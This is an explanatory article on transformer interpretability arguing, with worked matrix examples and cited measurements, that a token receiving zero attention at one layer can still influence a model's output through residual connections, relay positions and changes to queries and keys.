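# Why zero attention at one layer need not mean zero influence in multi-layer transformers

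## Attention weights, residual connections and the meaning of influence

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction by passing vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. In each layer, an operation called attention uses numerical weights to move information between positions in the sequence. Anyone with access to the model can inspect these weights. In a model with more than one layer, a word can influence the output even if its attention weight at one layer is zero, though people often take a zero weight to mean that the word played no part.

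### Tokens, positions and layers

A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position in the sequence. Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then changes the vector at every position, but the token at that position stays the same.

The output usually comes from a single position, called the readout position. A causal language model, which writes text from left to right, predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. A classifier in the style of BERT, Google's text encoder, adds a token called CLS to the input and makes its prediction from the final vector at that token's position. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer BERT-style classifier to decide whether the verb after a phrase such as "the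 key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. The verb should be singular to agree with "key", but the plural noun "cabinets" is closer to it.

Each layer, or block, has two parts. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write them as two additions. With xᵢ for the vector at position i as it enters the layer, and n positions in all:

yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xₙ)ᵢ

zᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

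The next layer takes zᵢ as its input xᵢ. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that applies the same transformation to the vector at each position separately, so only attention can carry information between positions.

The "xᵢ +" and "yᵢ +" are the residual connections, which make each layer add to what a position already holds rather than replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the recursion to show that the vector at a position after any number of layers equals its embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added there so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that information added to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream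 as the only channel through which a model's components communicate across layers and positions.

These equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the 2017 design applied after each addition and that many later models apply before each part. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, one can fold most of the step into neighbouring weights. The restriction to a fixed input matters when the aim is to change the input and observe the output. However, normalisation acts on each position separately, so it adds no connection between positions.

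### How attention produces its weights

Attention runs in several heads at once. Each head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key at each position j and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. That gives a score sᵢⱼ. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

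aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Scores of 2, 1 and −5, for example, give weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007. The weights for a given reading position i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head's attention matrix contains these weights, with one row for each reading position and one column for each position being read, so every row sums to 1.

The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and another learned matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. The heads' outputs are added together, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the whole attention part as one sum over heads and positions, in which each term is a weight times a transformed value vector. A term with weight 0 drops out. This supports the narrow claim that a position with zero weight in one head of one layer contributes nothing to that head's output.

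A causal language model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a position must not have access to later tokens, which include the one being predicted. Vaswani and colleagues prevent this access with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so its attention weight is exactly zero. BERT-style encoders have no such mask, and any position can attend to any other.

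### Above the first layer, a position is more than its token

At the first layer, each position's vector is the embedding of its token, so a weight on the position is effectively a weight on the token. This is no longer true at the second layer. In the earlier example, "the key to the cabinets", the vector at "cabinets" enters the second layer as the sum of the embedding of "cabinets", whatever the first layer's heads added (quite possibly from "key"), and the MLP's output, computed from those two. If the readout position gives this vector a weight of 0.6, the weight applies to the whole sum and doesn't show how much came from each token.

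Abnar and Zuidema distinguish embedding attention from token attention. A layer's weights record embedding attention, which is attention to the vectors at positions, but people usually want to know token attention, which is reliance on the original input tokens. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) make the same point about text classifiers in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, since attention in these models is typically over internal representations that each encode a range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues dislike the common habit of calling the vectors "embeddings" at every layer because they believe the residual stream at a position often reserves space for information about other tokens. How much of this context mixing happens in trained models has to be measured, but the block equations do not limit it to a small amount.

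### What "zero attention" can mean

A token's direct attention is the attention weight from the readout position to that token's position, in a given head at a given layer. Reports that this weight is "zero" cover several different situations.

Meister and colleagues note that a softmax weight can be exactly 0 only if the score is minus infinity, so blank cells on an attention heat map are usually weights too small for the colour scale to show. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how much attention a position gives to one 80 tokens earlier. Averaged over all layers and heads, it was between 0.001 and 0.002 in GPT-2, a small Llama model and OPT-1.3B, whereas an even split over 80 positions would give 0.0125. These averages can hide large weights in individual heads. The GPT-2 model they tested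 has 144 heads, so for any one reading position, a mean of 0.001 could come from a single head giving 0.144 and the other 143 giving nothing.

An input with a small attention weight can also have a comparatively large effect on the output. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers with a CLS readout to sort elliptic curves into two classes from 128 numbers per curve. To measure each number's effect, Konda copied the vector at its position from a run on a curve of one class into a run on a curve of the other. The 31st number had the largest effect, closing 3.4% of the gap between the two outputs, yet its attention weight from CLS was below 0.01 in the head that Konda tabulated. The 11th number had a weight of 0.101 in that head and an effect under 1%. This is limited evidence because the weights come from one first-layer head, and other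 heads may have given the 31st number more attention. A weight below 0.01 is also not necessarily low, since an even split over 129 positions would give each about 0.008.

Exact zeros come from rules such as the causal mask and the sliding window. With a sliding window, each position attends only to the most recent W positions, and everything older gets a weight of exactly zero at that layer. According to DeLise and Cromelin, Mistral 7B uses such windows throughout, and Meta's Muse Glimmer follows every three window layers with one layer of full attention. Some replacements for the softmax, such as sparsemax, also give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero.

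What one can infer from a zero attention weight depends on its source. A mask or a window depends only on position, so its zeros hold for any token at that position. A sparsemax zero, like a tiny softmax weight, depends on the token itself, because a different token would have a different key and may receive a much larger weight. Such a weight is evidence that the original token added little through that head, but it doesn't show what the head would have done with another token in its place.

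A readout position that gives a token zero attention at layer 5 may still have attended to it at layer 2, and the residual connection carries the result forward. Zero attention to the token in every head of every layer is a much stronger condition that blocks every direct route, but information from the token can still reach the readout position indirectly through other positions.

Attention weights of exactly zero do rule out influence in one case, causal masking. The mask stops every position, at every layer, from attending to later positions. This leaves no indirect path for information to travel backward, so the output at a position cannot depend on any later token.

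### Influence and how to estimate it

The influence of a token is how much the output changes when that token is changed or removed. The output might be the probability of the correct class, or the raw score behind that probability. Influence depends on the specific change made to the token. For example, replacing "key" with "keys" should change the verb from singular to plural, but replacing it with "lock" should leave the verb singular.

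Researchers commonly use two estimates. The gradient estimate takes the derivative of the output f with respect to the token's embedding eᵢ and measures its length. Meister and colleagues divide this by the total over all tokens, so that the results read as shares:

gᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂f/∂eₖ‖

One backward pass through the network yields the figure for every token, but it measures only the slope at a single point. A model that already gives "singular" a probability of 0.999 may hardly respond to small changes in the embedding of "key", even if replacing the word with "keys" would change the answer. The softmax inside each head can also become flat. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push it into regions with extremely small gradients, so they divide the scores by the square root of the dimension. Converting the gradients to shares can hide how small they are, because the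 shares sum to 1 even if every token's gradient is negligible. Barez and colleagues also warn that attribution methods, including gradient-based ones, can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

Blank-out changes the input for real. Abnar and Zuidema replace each token in turn with UNK, a placeholder for unknown words, and record the change in the probability of the correct class:

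bᵢ = |f(x) − f(x with token i replaced by UNK)|

This takes one extra run per token, and no replacement is quite neutral. Dangal and Shakya used a newline as the replacement and acknowledge that it carries structural meaning in some tokenizers. Their repeat runs with identical settings also gave damage estimates that differed by up to a factor of two. Redundancy can instead make a token's influence look too small. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that information about an object is spread over several image tokens, so blocking them one at a time may miss the important ones. Similarly, if a text mentions a name twice and one mention is blanked out, the other may supply the same information, so each mention scores close to zero.

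An imperfect replacement matters less when the question is only whether any route exists from a token to the output. If the output changes, some route carried the change. That route may not be indirect, however, because the replacement may have received direct attention that the original token did not. Ruling this out requires a mask or window that keeps the weight at zero for any token, or an experiment that forces the weights to zero.

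### From "no attention" to "no influence"

The inference at issue is that a token had zero or near-zero influence on the output because the readout position gives it zero or near-zero attention.

People often infer a token's influence from its attention weights because every run of the model produces them, they look like shares of something, and they make good pictures. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and in 2020 Abnar and Zuidema called visualising the weights the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. The habit has spread beyond language research. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports that users typically interpret the weights as the importance of one token to another. In work on models that combine images and text, *Look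 on Demand* (2026) partly attributes the limited influence of image tokens to their getting less attention than text tokens, and *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) treats the small share of attention that answer tokens give to the image as a problem to fix. H2O and SnapKV save memory during text generation by keeping the tokens that have received the most attention. Dangal and Shakya note that this assumes attention tracks causal importance.

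Inferring influence from attention weights often works tolerably well in practice. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) describes tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, in which masking the image tokens with low image-to-text attention had little effect on performance, while masking those with high attention reduced it considerably. But the other image tokens could still attend to the masked ones. The result is therefore equally consistent with the low-attention tokens not mattering and with other image tokens passing on the information that mattered. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) found attention patterns to be a fair guide to influence for whole layers but a poor one for single heads. Across 448 heads, the attention a head gave to certain name tokens had a rank correlation of 0.01 with how much disabling that head weakened the effect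 of the names.

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on how one defines explanation. Influence is easier to assess, because one can change the token and check whether the output changes.

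*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual reading of attention maps. The first is that the vector at a position still represents the token that started there, and the second is that the weights reflect the flow of information. Inferring zero influence from zero attention requires a stronger assumption than the first, namely that the token's information stays at its own position through every layer and none of it reaches any other vector that the readout position reads.

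## How a token with zero attention can still reach the output

Attention can copy a token's information to other positions, where residual connections preserve it and later layers can copy it again. The algebra is simplest in a transformer with one head per layer, no MLPs, no normalisation, and attention that moves the vectors themselves instead of transformed value vectors.

### Two layers as a sum of four terms

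Let the rows of a matrix X₀ be the embeddings at the n positions, and let A₁ be the attention matrix of layer 1. Attention produces A₁X₀ and the residual connection adds X₀, so the layer outputs (I + A₁)X₀. The identity matrix I stands for each position keeping its own vector. Layer 2 does the same with its own matrix A₂:

X₂ = (I + A₂)(I + A₁)X₀ = (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)X₀

Abnar and Zuidema multiply the same matrices, after rescaling them, in attention rollout. Each term in the sum describes a way for a token's embedding to get through the two layers:

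- I leaves the embedding at its own position through both layers.
- A₁ moves it to another position at layer 1, and the residual connection there carries it past layer 2.
- A₂ moves it at layer 2, after the residual connection at its own position has carried it past layer 1.
- A₂A₁ moves it twice, first to an intermediate position and then on from there.

A heat map of layer 1 shows A₁ and a heat map of layer 2 shows A₂, but neither shows the product. For a readout position R and a token at position K, the entry in the product is

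(A₂A₁)ᴿᴷ = Σⱼ (A₂)ᴿʲ (A₁)ʲᴷ

The sum runs over every intermediate position j. It can be large even if R gives zero attention to K at both layers, as long as some position j attends to K at layer 1 and R attends to j at layer 2.

Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion". It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per end-to-end path. They note that *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) had already derived the same structure. That paper also counts the paths. At each of L layers, a path goes through one of H heads or bypasses them all on the residual connection. This gives (L choose l) × Hˡ paths that use exactly l heads, and (H + 1)ᴸ paths in total. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two and about 23 trillion in total. One head's attention weights describe a single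 step that many of these paths share.

### A worked example with three positions

This example has three positions in the order K, M, R, where R is the readout position. Each row below gives one position's attention weights on the others.

| Layer and reading position | Weight on K | Weight on M | Weight on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, K | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, M | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
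| Layer 2, R | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Token R never attends to token K. But token M attends to K at layer 1 with weight 0.8, and R attends to M at layer 2 with weight 0.9, so K reaches R with a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

It helps to follow the vectors. Write k, m and r for the three embeddings. After layer 1, position M holds its own embedding plus what it read, which comes to 0.8k + 1.2m. Two fifths of the vector at M now comes from K's token, and when R reads M at layer 2 it takes in both parts together. The final vector at R is

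0.72k + 1.63m + 1.65r

The coefficients add up to 4 because each layer doubles the total, so K supplies 18% of it. Replacing K's token changes k by some vector d and, if the attention weights stay the same, changes the final vector at R by 0.72d. Someone who looked only at R's attention would attribute everything R received from M to M's token.

Trained models do learn relays of this kind. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to count characters. At the second layer, the readout position attends almost entirely to one character, whose vector already holds the number of times that same character occurred earlier in the input.

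### Two routes that depend on storage

If R gives K zero weight at every layer, information from K can reach R only through M. If the weight is zero at just one layer, R's residual stream can also carry information that R got from K at an earlier layer, or K's residual stream can carry it to a later layer where R attends to K.

Suppose that at layer 1, R gives K a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while M attends only to itself. Layer 2 stays as in the table, so R gives K zero weight there. K's coefficient in the final vector is now 0.66, although a heat map of layer 2 would not show this influence. The A₁ term supplies 0.6, which R's residual connection carries past layer 2. The other 0.06 comes from R attending to its own position at layer 2 with weight 0.1.

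Now suppose that R reads K only at layer 2. R's layer 1 row is again (0, 0.5, 0.5), M still reads only itself, and R's layer 2 weights are 0.7 on K, 0.2 on M and 0.1 on itself. Despite the zero at layer 1, K's residual stream holds the embedding until R reads it. K's coefficient is 1.4. The A₂ term contributes 0.7, and A₂A₁ contributes another 0.7 because K read itself with weight 1 at layer 1, which doubled its vector.

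Removing the residual connections takes away every term except A₂A₁, which affects the three routes very differently:

| Route from K to R | Where R gives K zero weight | Coefficient with residual connections | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay through M | Both layers | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Early read, stored at R | Layer 2 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Late read, stored at K | Layer 1 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

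The relay is unchanged. K becomes the largest contributor to the final vector at R, which is now 0.72k + 0.23m + 0.05r, even though R never attends to K. The early read almost disappears, since the information R received at layer 1 is carried forward only in proportion to R's attention to itself at layer 2. The late read keeps half its coefficient because K is the first position, and under a causal mask the first position can attend only to itself. In a BERT-style encoder, K could give all its layer 1 attention to M. The late read would then have a coefficient of 0.70 with residual connections and zero without them, because K's position would no longer hold any of K's token by layer 2.

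A token that gets zero attention at one layer can still influence the output without residual connections, although storage mostly depends on them. Dong and colleagues describe the effect of residual connections in terms of path length. Without them, every path passes through a head at each layer. Residual connections add paths of every shorter length, including one that skips all the heads.

"Attention Is Not All You Need" also proves that in a network of pure attention, with no residual connections or MLPs and with a bound on the size of the weight matrices, the vectors at different positions converge on a single vector at a doubly exponential rate as layers are added. The paper infers that attention networks with residual connections rely heavily on short paths, which is a reason to doubt that long relays matter much. However, the theorem concerns what keeps positions different from one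 another, and it doesn't measure how much of a given token reaches the readout position. A long relay could still matter for a particular prediction.

### What changes in a real transformer

A real head multiplies the vectors it reads by a value matrix and an output matrix, which combine into a single matrix W. A path through a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2 then has both a weight from A₂A₁ and a matrix, W₂W₁, that transforms the vectors it carries. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a head with its own attention pattern and weight matrix. They often see heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that two previous-token heads in sequence may already have the same effect.

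The matrix W₂W₁ can also block a path that the attention weights leave open. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands. If the layer 2 head reads only from dimensions the layer 1 head did not write to, W₂W₁ is zero and nothing gets through, whatever the attention weights are. The 0.72 in the example is therefore the weight of a path, and the influence along that path in a real model could be large or zero.

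Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads, which are paths through two attention heads, contributed in a two-layer model without MLPs. They recorded every attention pattern, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and no head's output added to the residual stream, which left only the path that skips all the heads. They saved each head's output from that run and added it to the residual stream in the next run, which allowed paths through one head. Repeating this step allowed paths through two. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures what the longer paths add, and paths through two heads added little. The researchers suspect that these paths matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, but an experiment on a two-layer model cannot settle that.

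Normalisation and MLPs complicate the algebra without changing which positions can reach which. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) exactly decompose the attention part of a layer, including its residual connection and normalisation. The output at position i is a sum of transformed vectors, one for each position j, plus a constant and a bias term. When j differs from i, the vector is weighted by i's attention to j and vanishes if those weights are all zero. When j is i, the sum also includes the residual vector, so a position that gives itself no attention still keeps what it held. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum, so the decomposition is exact for a given input, but its terms change when the input does.

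An MLP is nonlinear, so one cannot expand it into a sum of paths. It can amplify, transform or erase the information that attention has brought to its position. Elhage and colleagues found hints of erasure in some MLP neurons and attention heads. The neurons' output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, while the heads mainly make each position attend to itself and appear to write the negative of what they read. Information that R read from a token in an early layer may therefore be gone from R's residual stream a few layers later.

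Routes can also cancel each other out, so a token with an open path to the output may still have little influence on it, and that influence has to be tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the direct effect of model components on the output with their total effect, which includes everything that passes through later components. In two of the components they highlight, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, by a factor of about 5 in one and about 12 in the other, so the indirect effect must have cancelled most of the direct effect.

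### Changing where a later layer looks

Path expansion treats the attention matrices as fixed, which Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention patterns. In a model without MLPs or normalisation, this makes the output a linear function of the input tokens. In an actual run, however, changing a token can also change the patterns, because each layer computes its queries and keys from the residual stream.

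For a single head, let aⱼ and vⱼ be the weights and values before a token is replaced, and a′ⱼ and v′ⱼ the ones afterwards. The change in the head's output splits exactly into two parts:

Σⱼ a′ⱼv′ⱼ − Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ aⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ) + Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)v′ⱼ

The sum with v′ⱼ − vⱼ is the change in the values the head moves, which path expansion tracks. The sum with a′ⱼ − aⱼ is the change in the head's attention weights. If K's value is the only one the replacement changes, and K had zero weight, the first sum is zero, but the second can still be nonzero.

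The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B before, the head raises the probability of B after the next A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Continuing the pattern takes two heads in different layers.

At the earlier layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to the first A and writes information about it into B's residual stream. At the later layer, the second A is the readout position, and the induction head's query there matches keys that encode "the token before this one was A". B's key encodes this, so the induction head attends to B and copies it to the output. One-layer models have no induction heads, because a first-layer key contains no information about neighbouring tokens.

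The induction head gives the first A little or no attention, yet its operation depends on that token. If another token replaces the first A, the key at B no longer matches. According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head that finds no match attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

In the three-position example, K would be the first A, M would be B and R would be the second A. M attends to K, and R then attends to M. But R copies B's identity from M, and the layer 2 value matrix may discard what M picked up from K. In that case the path with weight 0.72 carries no information from K, but K still controls the output because its information is part of M's key.

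Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined such a case in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The group's earlier method froze the attention patterns and traced the answer back to the "Sally" token, which left open why the model had attended to that token. Their newer method instead writes the residual streams on the query and key sides as sums of interpretable components, or features, which breaks an attention score down into a sum over pairs of features.

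For the heads that copied "Sally", an important pair of features included one on the key side that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had carried information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. The researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the attention scores of a chosen 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Because the intervention did not change the values at "Sally", this is good evidence for influence through the keys. However, the experiment covers only one prompt, and the method explains the attention scores but not the weights, which the softmax computes from the scores at all the attended positions.

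A token can also act on the query side. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads called Name Movers attend from the last position to earlier names and copy them. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59.

The Name Movers attend less to "John" because the name is repeated. Heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and record that the name is a duplicate. S-Inhibition Heads at the last position read this record and write it into the Name Movers' queries, which lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John". The first "John" therefore helps produce the answer "Mary" through two intermediate steps and a query, and this same path reduces the attention it receives from the heads that write the answer.

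To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's contribution to the Name Movers' queries with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. For four heads, the swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Because the swap directly changed only the queries, the drop came from a change in where the Name Movers attended. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) later traced the same task one prompt at a time in three language models and found no single circuit behind it. The circuits varied systematically with the prompt's structure, so a route found on one input may not be used on another.

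### Why the gradient misses a token that could attract attention

The gradient is a poor guide to changes in where a head looks. Take a head that reads three positions with weights aⱼ, scores sⱼ and output o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Position K can affect this output through its value or through its score, and the two derivatives are

∂o/∂v_K = a_K (times the identity matrix)

∂o/∂s_K = a_K (v_K − o)

The value-side and key-side gradients through this edge both contain the factor a_K, the softmax weight on K, so they go to zero as a_K does. Gradients along other paths, such as the relay through M, can remain large.

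A vanishing gradient means only that small changes to K have little effect through this head. Suppose the scores are 2 for M, 1 for R and −5 for K, so that K's weight is about 0.0007. Let each value be a single number, 1 at K and 0 elsewhere, so that the output equals K's weight. If we replace K's token with one that has the same value but a score of 4, multiplying the gradient by the change in score gives a predicted increase in output of about 0.006. The output actually rises by about 0.84, roughly 140 times as much.

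The new token also reduces the attention weights on the other tokens. M's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.11, so the output could change even if the new token's value were zero.

Kramár and colleagues found this problem in practice while testing attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, the method badly underestimated the large effects of many queries and keys. In many of these cases, the replacement changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests that the flat parts of the softmax caused the errors. They fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes and accounted for most of the false negatives that their improvements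 removed in that test. The 2026 circuit-tracing work on prompts also measures changes in the true attention weight and allows for competition between positions.

The derivative with respect to M's score is also close to zero when a head gives M nearly all its attention, because the head's output o is then nearly equal to v_M. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends confidently to B, the gradient on B's key is small, so a gradient-based method attributes little influence to the A before it. That A determined where the head attended, yet it can score low on both direct attention and the gradient, even though replacing it would reveal its influence.

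### When zero attention does rule out influence

Replacing a token cannot affect the output if two conditions hold. The layered graph must have no path from the token to the readout position, and the replacement must not change the attention pattern in a way that opens such a path or redirects what the readout position receives.

The layered graph has one node for each position at each layer. To check for a path, we mark the node that holds the token's embedding and work upward. At each layer, we mark a position if it was marked at the layer below, because the residual connection links the two nodes, or if any of its heads attends with nonzero weight to a position marked there. If the final node at the readout position remains unmarked, no path exists for the attention weights in that run.

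Suppose the token is replaced and every unmarked node keeps the same attention weights. An unmarked node reads only from unmarked nodes, since otherwise it would be marked. At the first layer, those nodes hold unchanged embeddings, so the unmarked nodes above them compute the same vectors as before. The same reasoning applies at every later layer, up to the readout position. The argument also holds for real transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation, because these use only the vector at their own position. The attention weights at marked nodes may change, because nothing those nodes compute reaches the output.

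In the three-position example, the two conditions can both hold if M stops reading K. Setting M's layer 1 row to (0, 1, 0) keeps the marks at position K and makes K's coefficient at R zero. Whether K can influence the output depends on why the weights are zero. If a mask prevents M and R from reading K, the output is the same for every token at K. If the zeros come from sparsemax, one must check the second condition separately for each replacement token at K.

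An ordinary softmax never gives an allowed position a weight of exactly zero, so influence can spread along every connection the mask permits, and only the mask can guarantee that a token has no influence. DeLise and Cromelin calculate that with a sliding window of W positions and L layers, a position can depend on tokens up to L(W − 1) positions back. With a window of 4 and three layers, the limit is 9, so changing a token 10 positions back cannot affect the output. A token between 4 and 9 positions back gets zero attention from the readout position in every head of every layer, but it can still reach the output through intermediate positions. A single layer of full attention anywhere in the stack removes the limit, because it gives every earlier token at least one path to the readout position.

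## How much tokens mix in trained models

An open path from a token to the output may carry a lot of information or almost none. Researchers have therefore measured how much the vector at a position still depends on the token that started there. The best-known measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and concern BERT and similar encoders. Work since 2025 covers current language models such as Llama and Gemma, but mostly with different measures, so comparing trends is safer than comparing numbers.

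### A token's share of its own position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, introduced a measure called Hidden Token Attribution. It applies the gradient estimate of influence to a vector inside the model instead of to the output. Let hⱼ be the vector at position j after some layer, and xᵢ the input embedding at position i. The contribution of token i to that vector is

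cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The researchers computed these shares for BERT-base, which has 12 layers, on 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. After the first layer, the median token contributed 30.6% of the vector at its own position. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, the largest contributor at each position was always that position's own token. By layer 6, another token contributed more at 18% of positions, and in the last two layers this rose to 30%.

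At the end of the network, the typical token still contributes 10.7% of the vector at its own position, about six times the 1.7% that an even split over 58 tokens would give it. Among the other tokens, the nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although the share from distant tokens grows in later layers. So if the readout position does not attend to a token, the positions right next to that token are the most likely to carry its information.

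Nouns, verbs and adjectives also keep larger shares of their own positions than determiners and prepositions do. The CLS position draws its context mainly from tokens near the boundary between the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's original training, which used CLS to predict whether the second sentence followed the first. They measured BERT before any fine-tuning, so a CLS position trained for another task may draw on different tokens.

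### Why a mixed vector can still identify its token

The same researchers also tested whether they could recover a token from its mixed vector, a property they call token identifiability. They trained a linear map from the vectors at a given layer back to the input embeddings, then chose the closest input embedding in the same sentence pair. In the last layer, this method identified the right token 93% of the time, against 1.7% for random guessing.

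This result is compatible with the contribution figures. If another token is the largest contributor at 30% of positions and the lookup fails at only 7%, then for at least 23% of positions, the vector depends most on another token but the lookup still identifies the position's own token.

This is because a contribution measures how sensitive the whole vector is, while the lookup can work with only a few directions in which the token's own information stays distinct. Suppose a token supplies a tenth of a 768-dimensional vector, in directions that other tokens hardly affect. A linear map can discard everything else, multiply what remains by ten and return the original embedding. The map also only has to distinguish one token from about 57 others, which takes far less information than reconstructing the embedding in full.

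Maps trained on one layer and tested on others fit this explanation. The map for layer 12 worked at least as well on nearly all earlier layers as on layer 12 itself, while the map for layer 1 fell below 70% by layers 11 and 12. One interpretation is that some directions hold the token's identity through all the layers, as context gradually fills other directions that also held it at the start.

However, the 93% may overstate how well the map recovers a token's identity, because the input embeddings also encode the token's position and the map could use that instead. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

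Much stronger recovery results now exist for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts produce different final vectors at the last position of a standard causal language model, with probability one over the random initial weights, and that training preserves this property. In about five billion comparisons between prompts, they found no matching vectors. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's internal vectors without error. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the observed vector.

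Perfect recovery of this kind is not evidence that a position mainly represents its own token. The theorem holds however small a trace the token leaves, and the algorithm uses the vectors at every position, not just the last. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the related point that the vectors determine the input in principle, but computing it efficiently is difficult.

The theorem implies that replacing any token in the prompt almost surely changes the final vector at the readout position, regardless of how much attention the token received. The proof requires that the last position can attend to the replaced token, so it does not cover tokens outside a sliding window. Where the proof applies, a token's influence may be negligible, but it will almost never be exactly zero.

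### How much one layer changes a position

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured mixing one layer at a time and got much lower figures. They split the output of a layer's attention part exactly into two vectors. One, which they call the context-mixing effect, comes from other positions. The other, the preserving effect, comes from the position itself, through the residual connection and through its attention to itself. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

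r = ‖from other positions‖ / (‖from other positions‖ + ‖from the position itself‖)

The result depends heavily on how much of the attention part one includes. These are the averages over all layers and positions for 992 passages from Wikipedia:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
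| Attention weights, with half the output credited to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judging by the attention weights alone, each layer appears to replace almost everything at a position with context. Once the calculation includes the residual connection and normalisation, more than four fifths of the output comes from what the position already held. Attention rollout assumes the amount of mixing in the third row, which is too high by a factor of more than two for these models.

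Across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, the mean was 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and it barely changed on three other datasets. Individual positions in BERT-base varied much more, from 1.3% to 61.3%. The mean also differed with model size. It was 37% in a two-layer BERT and 15% in the 24-layer version.

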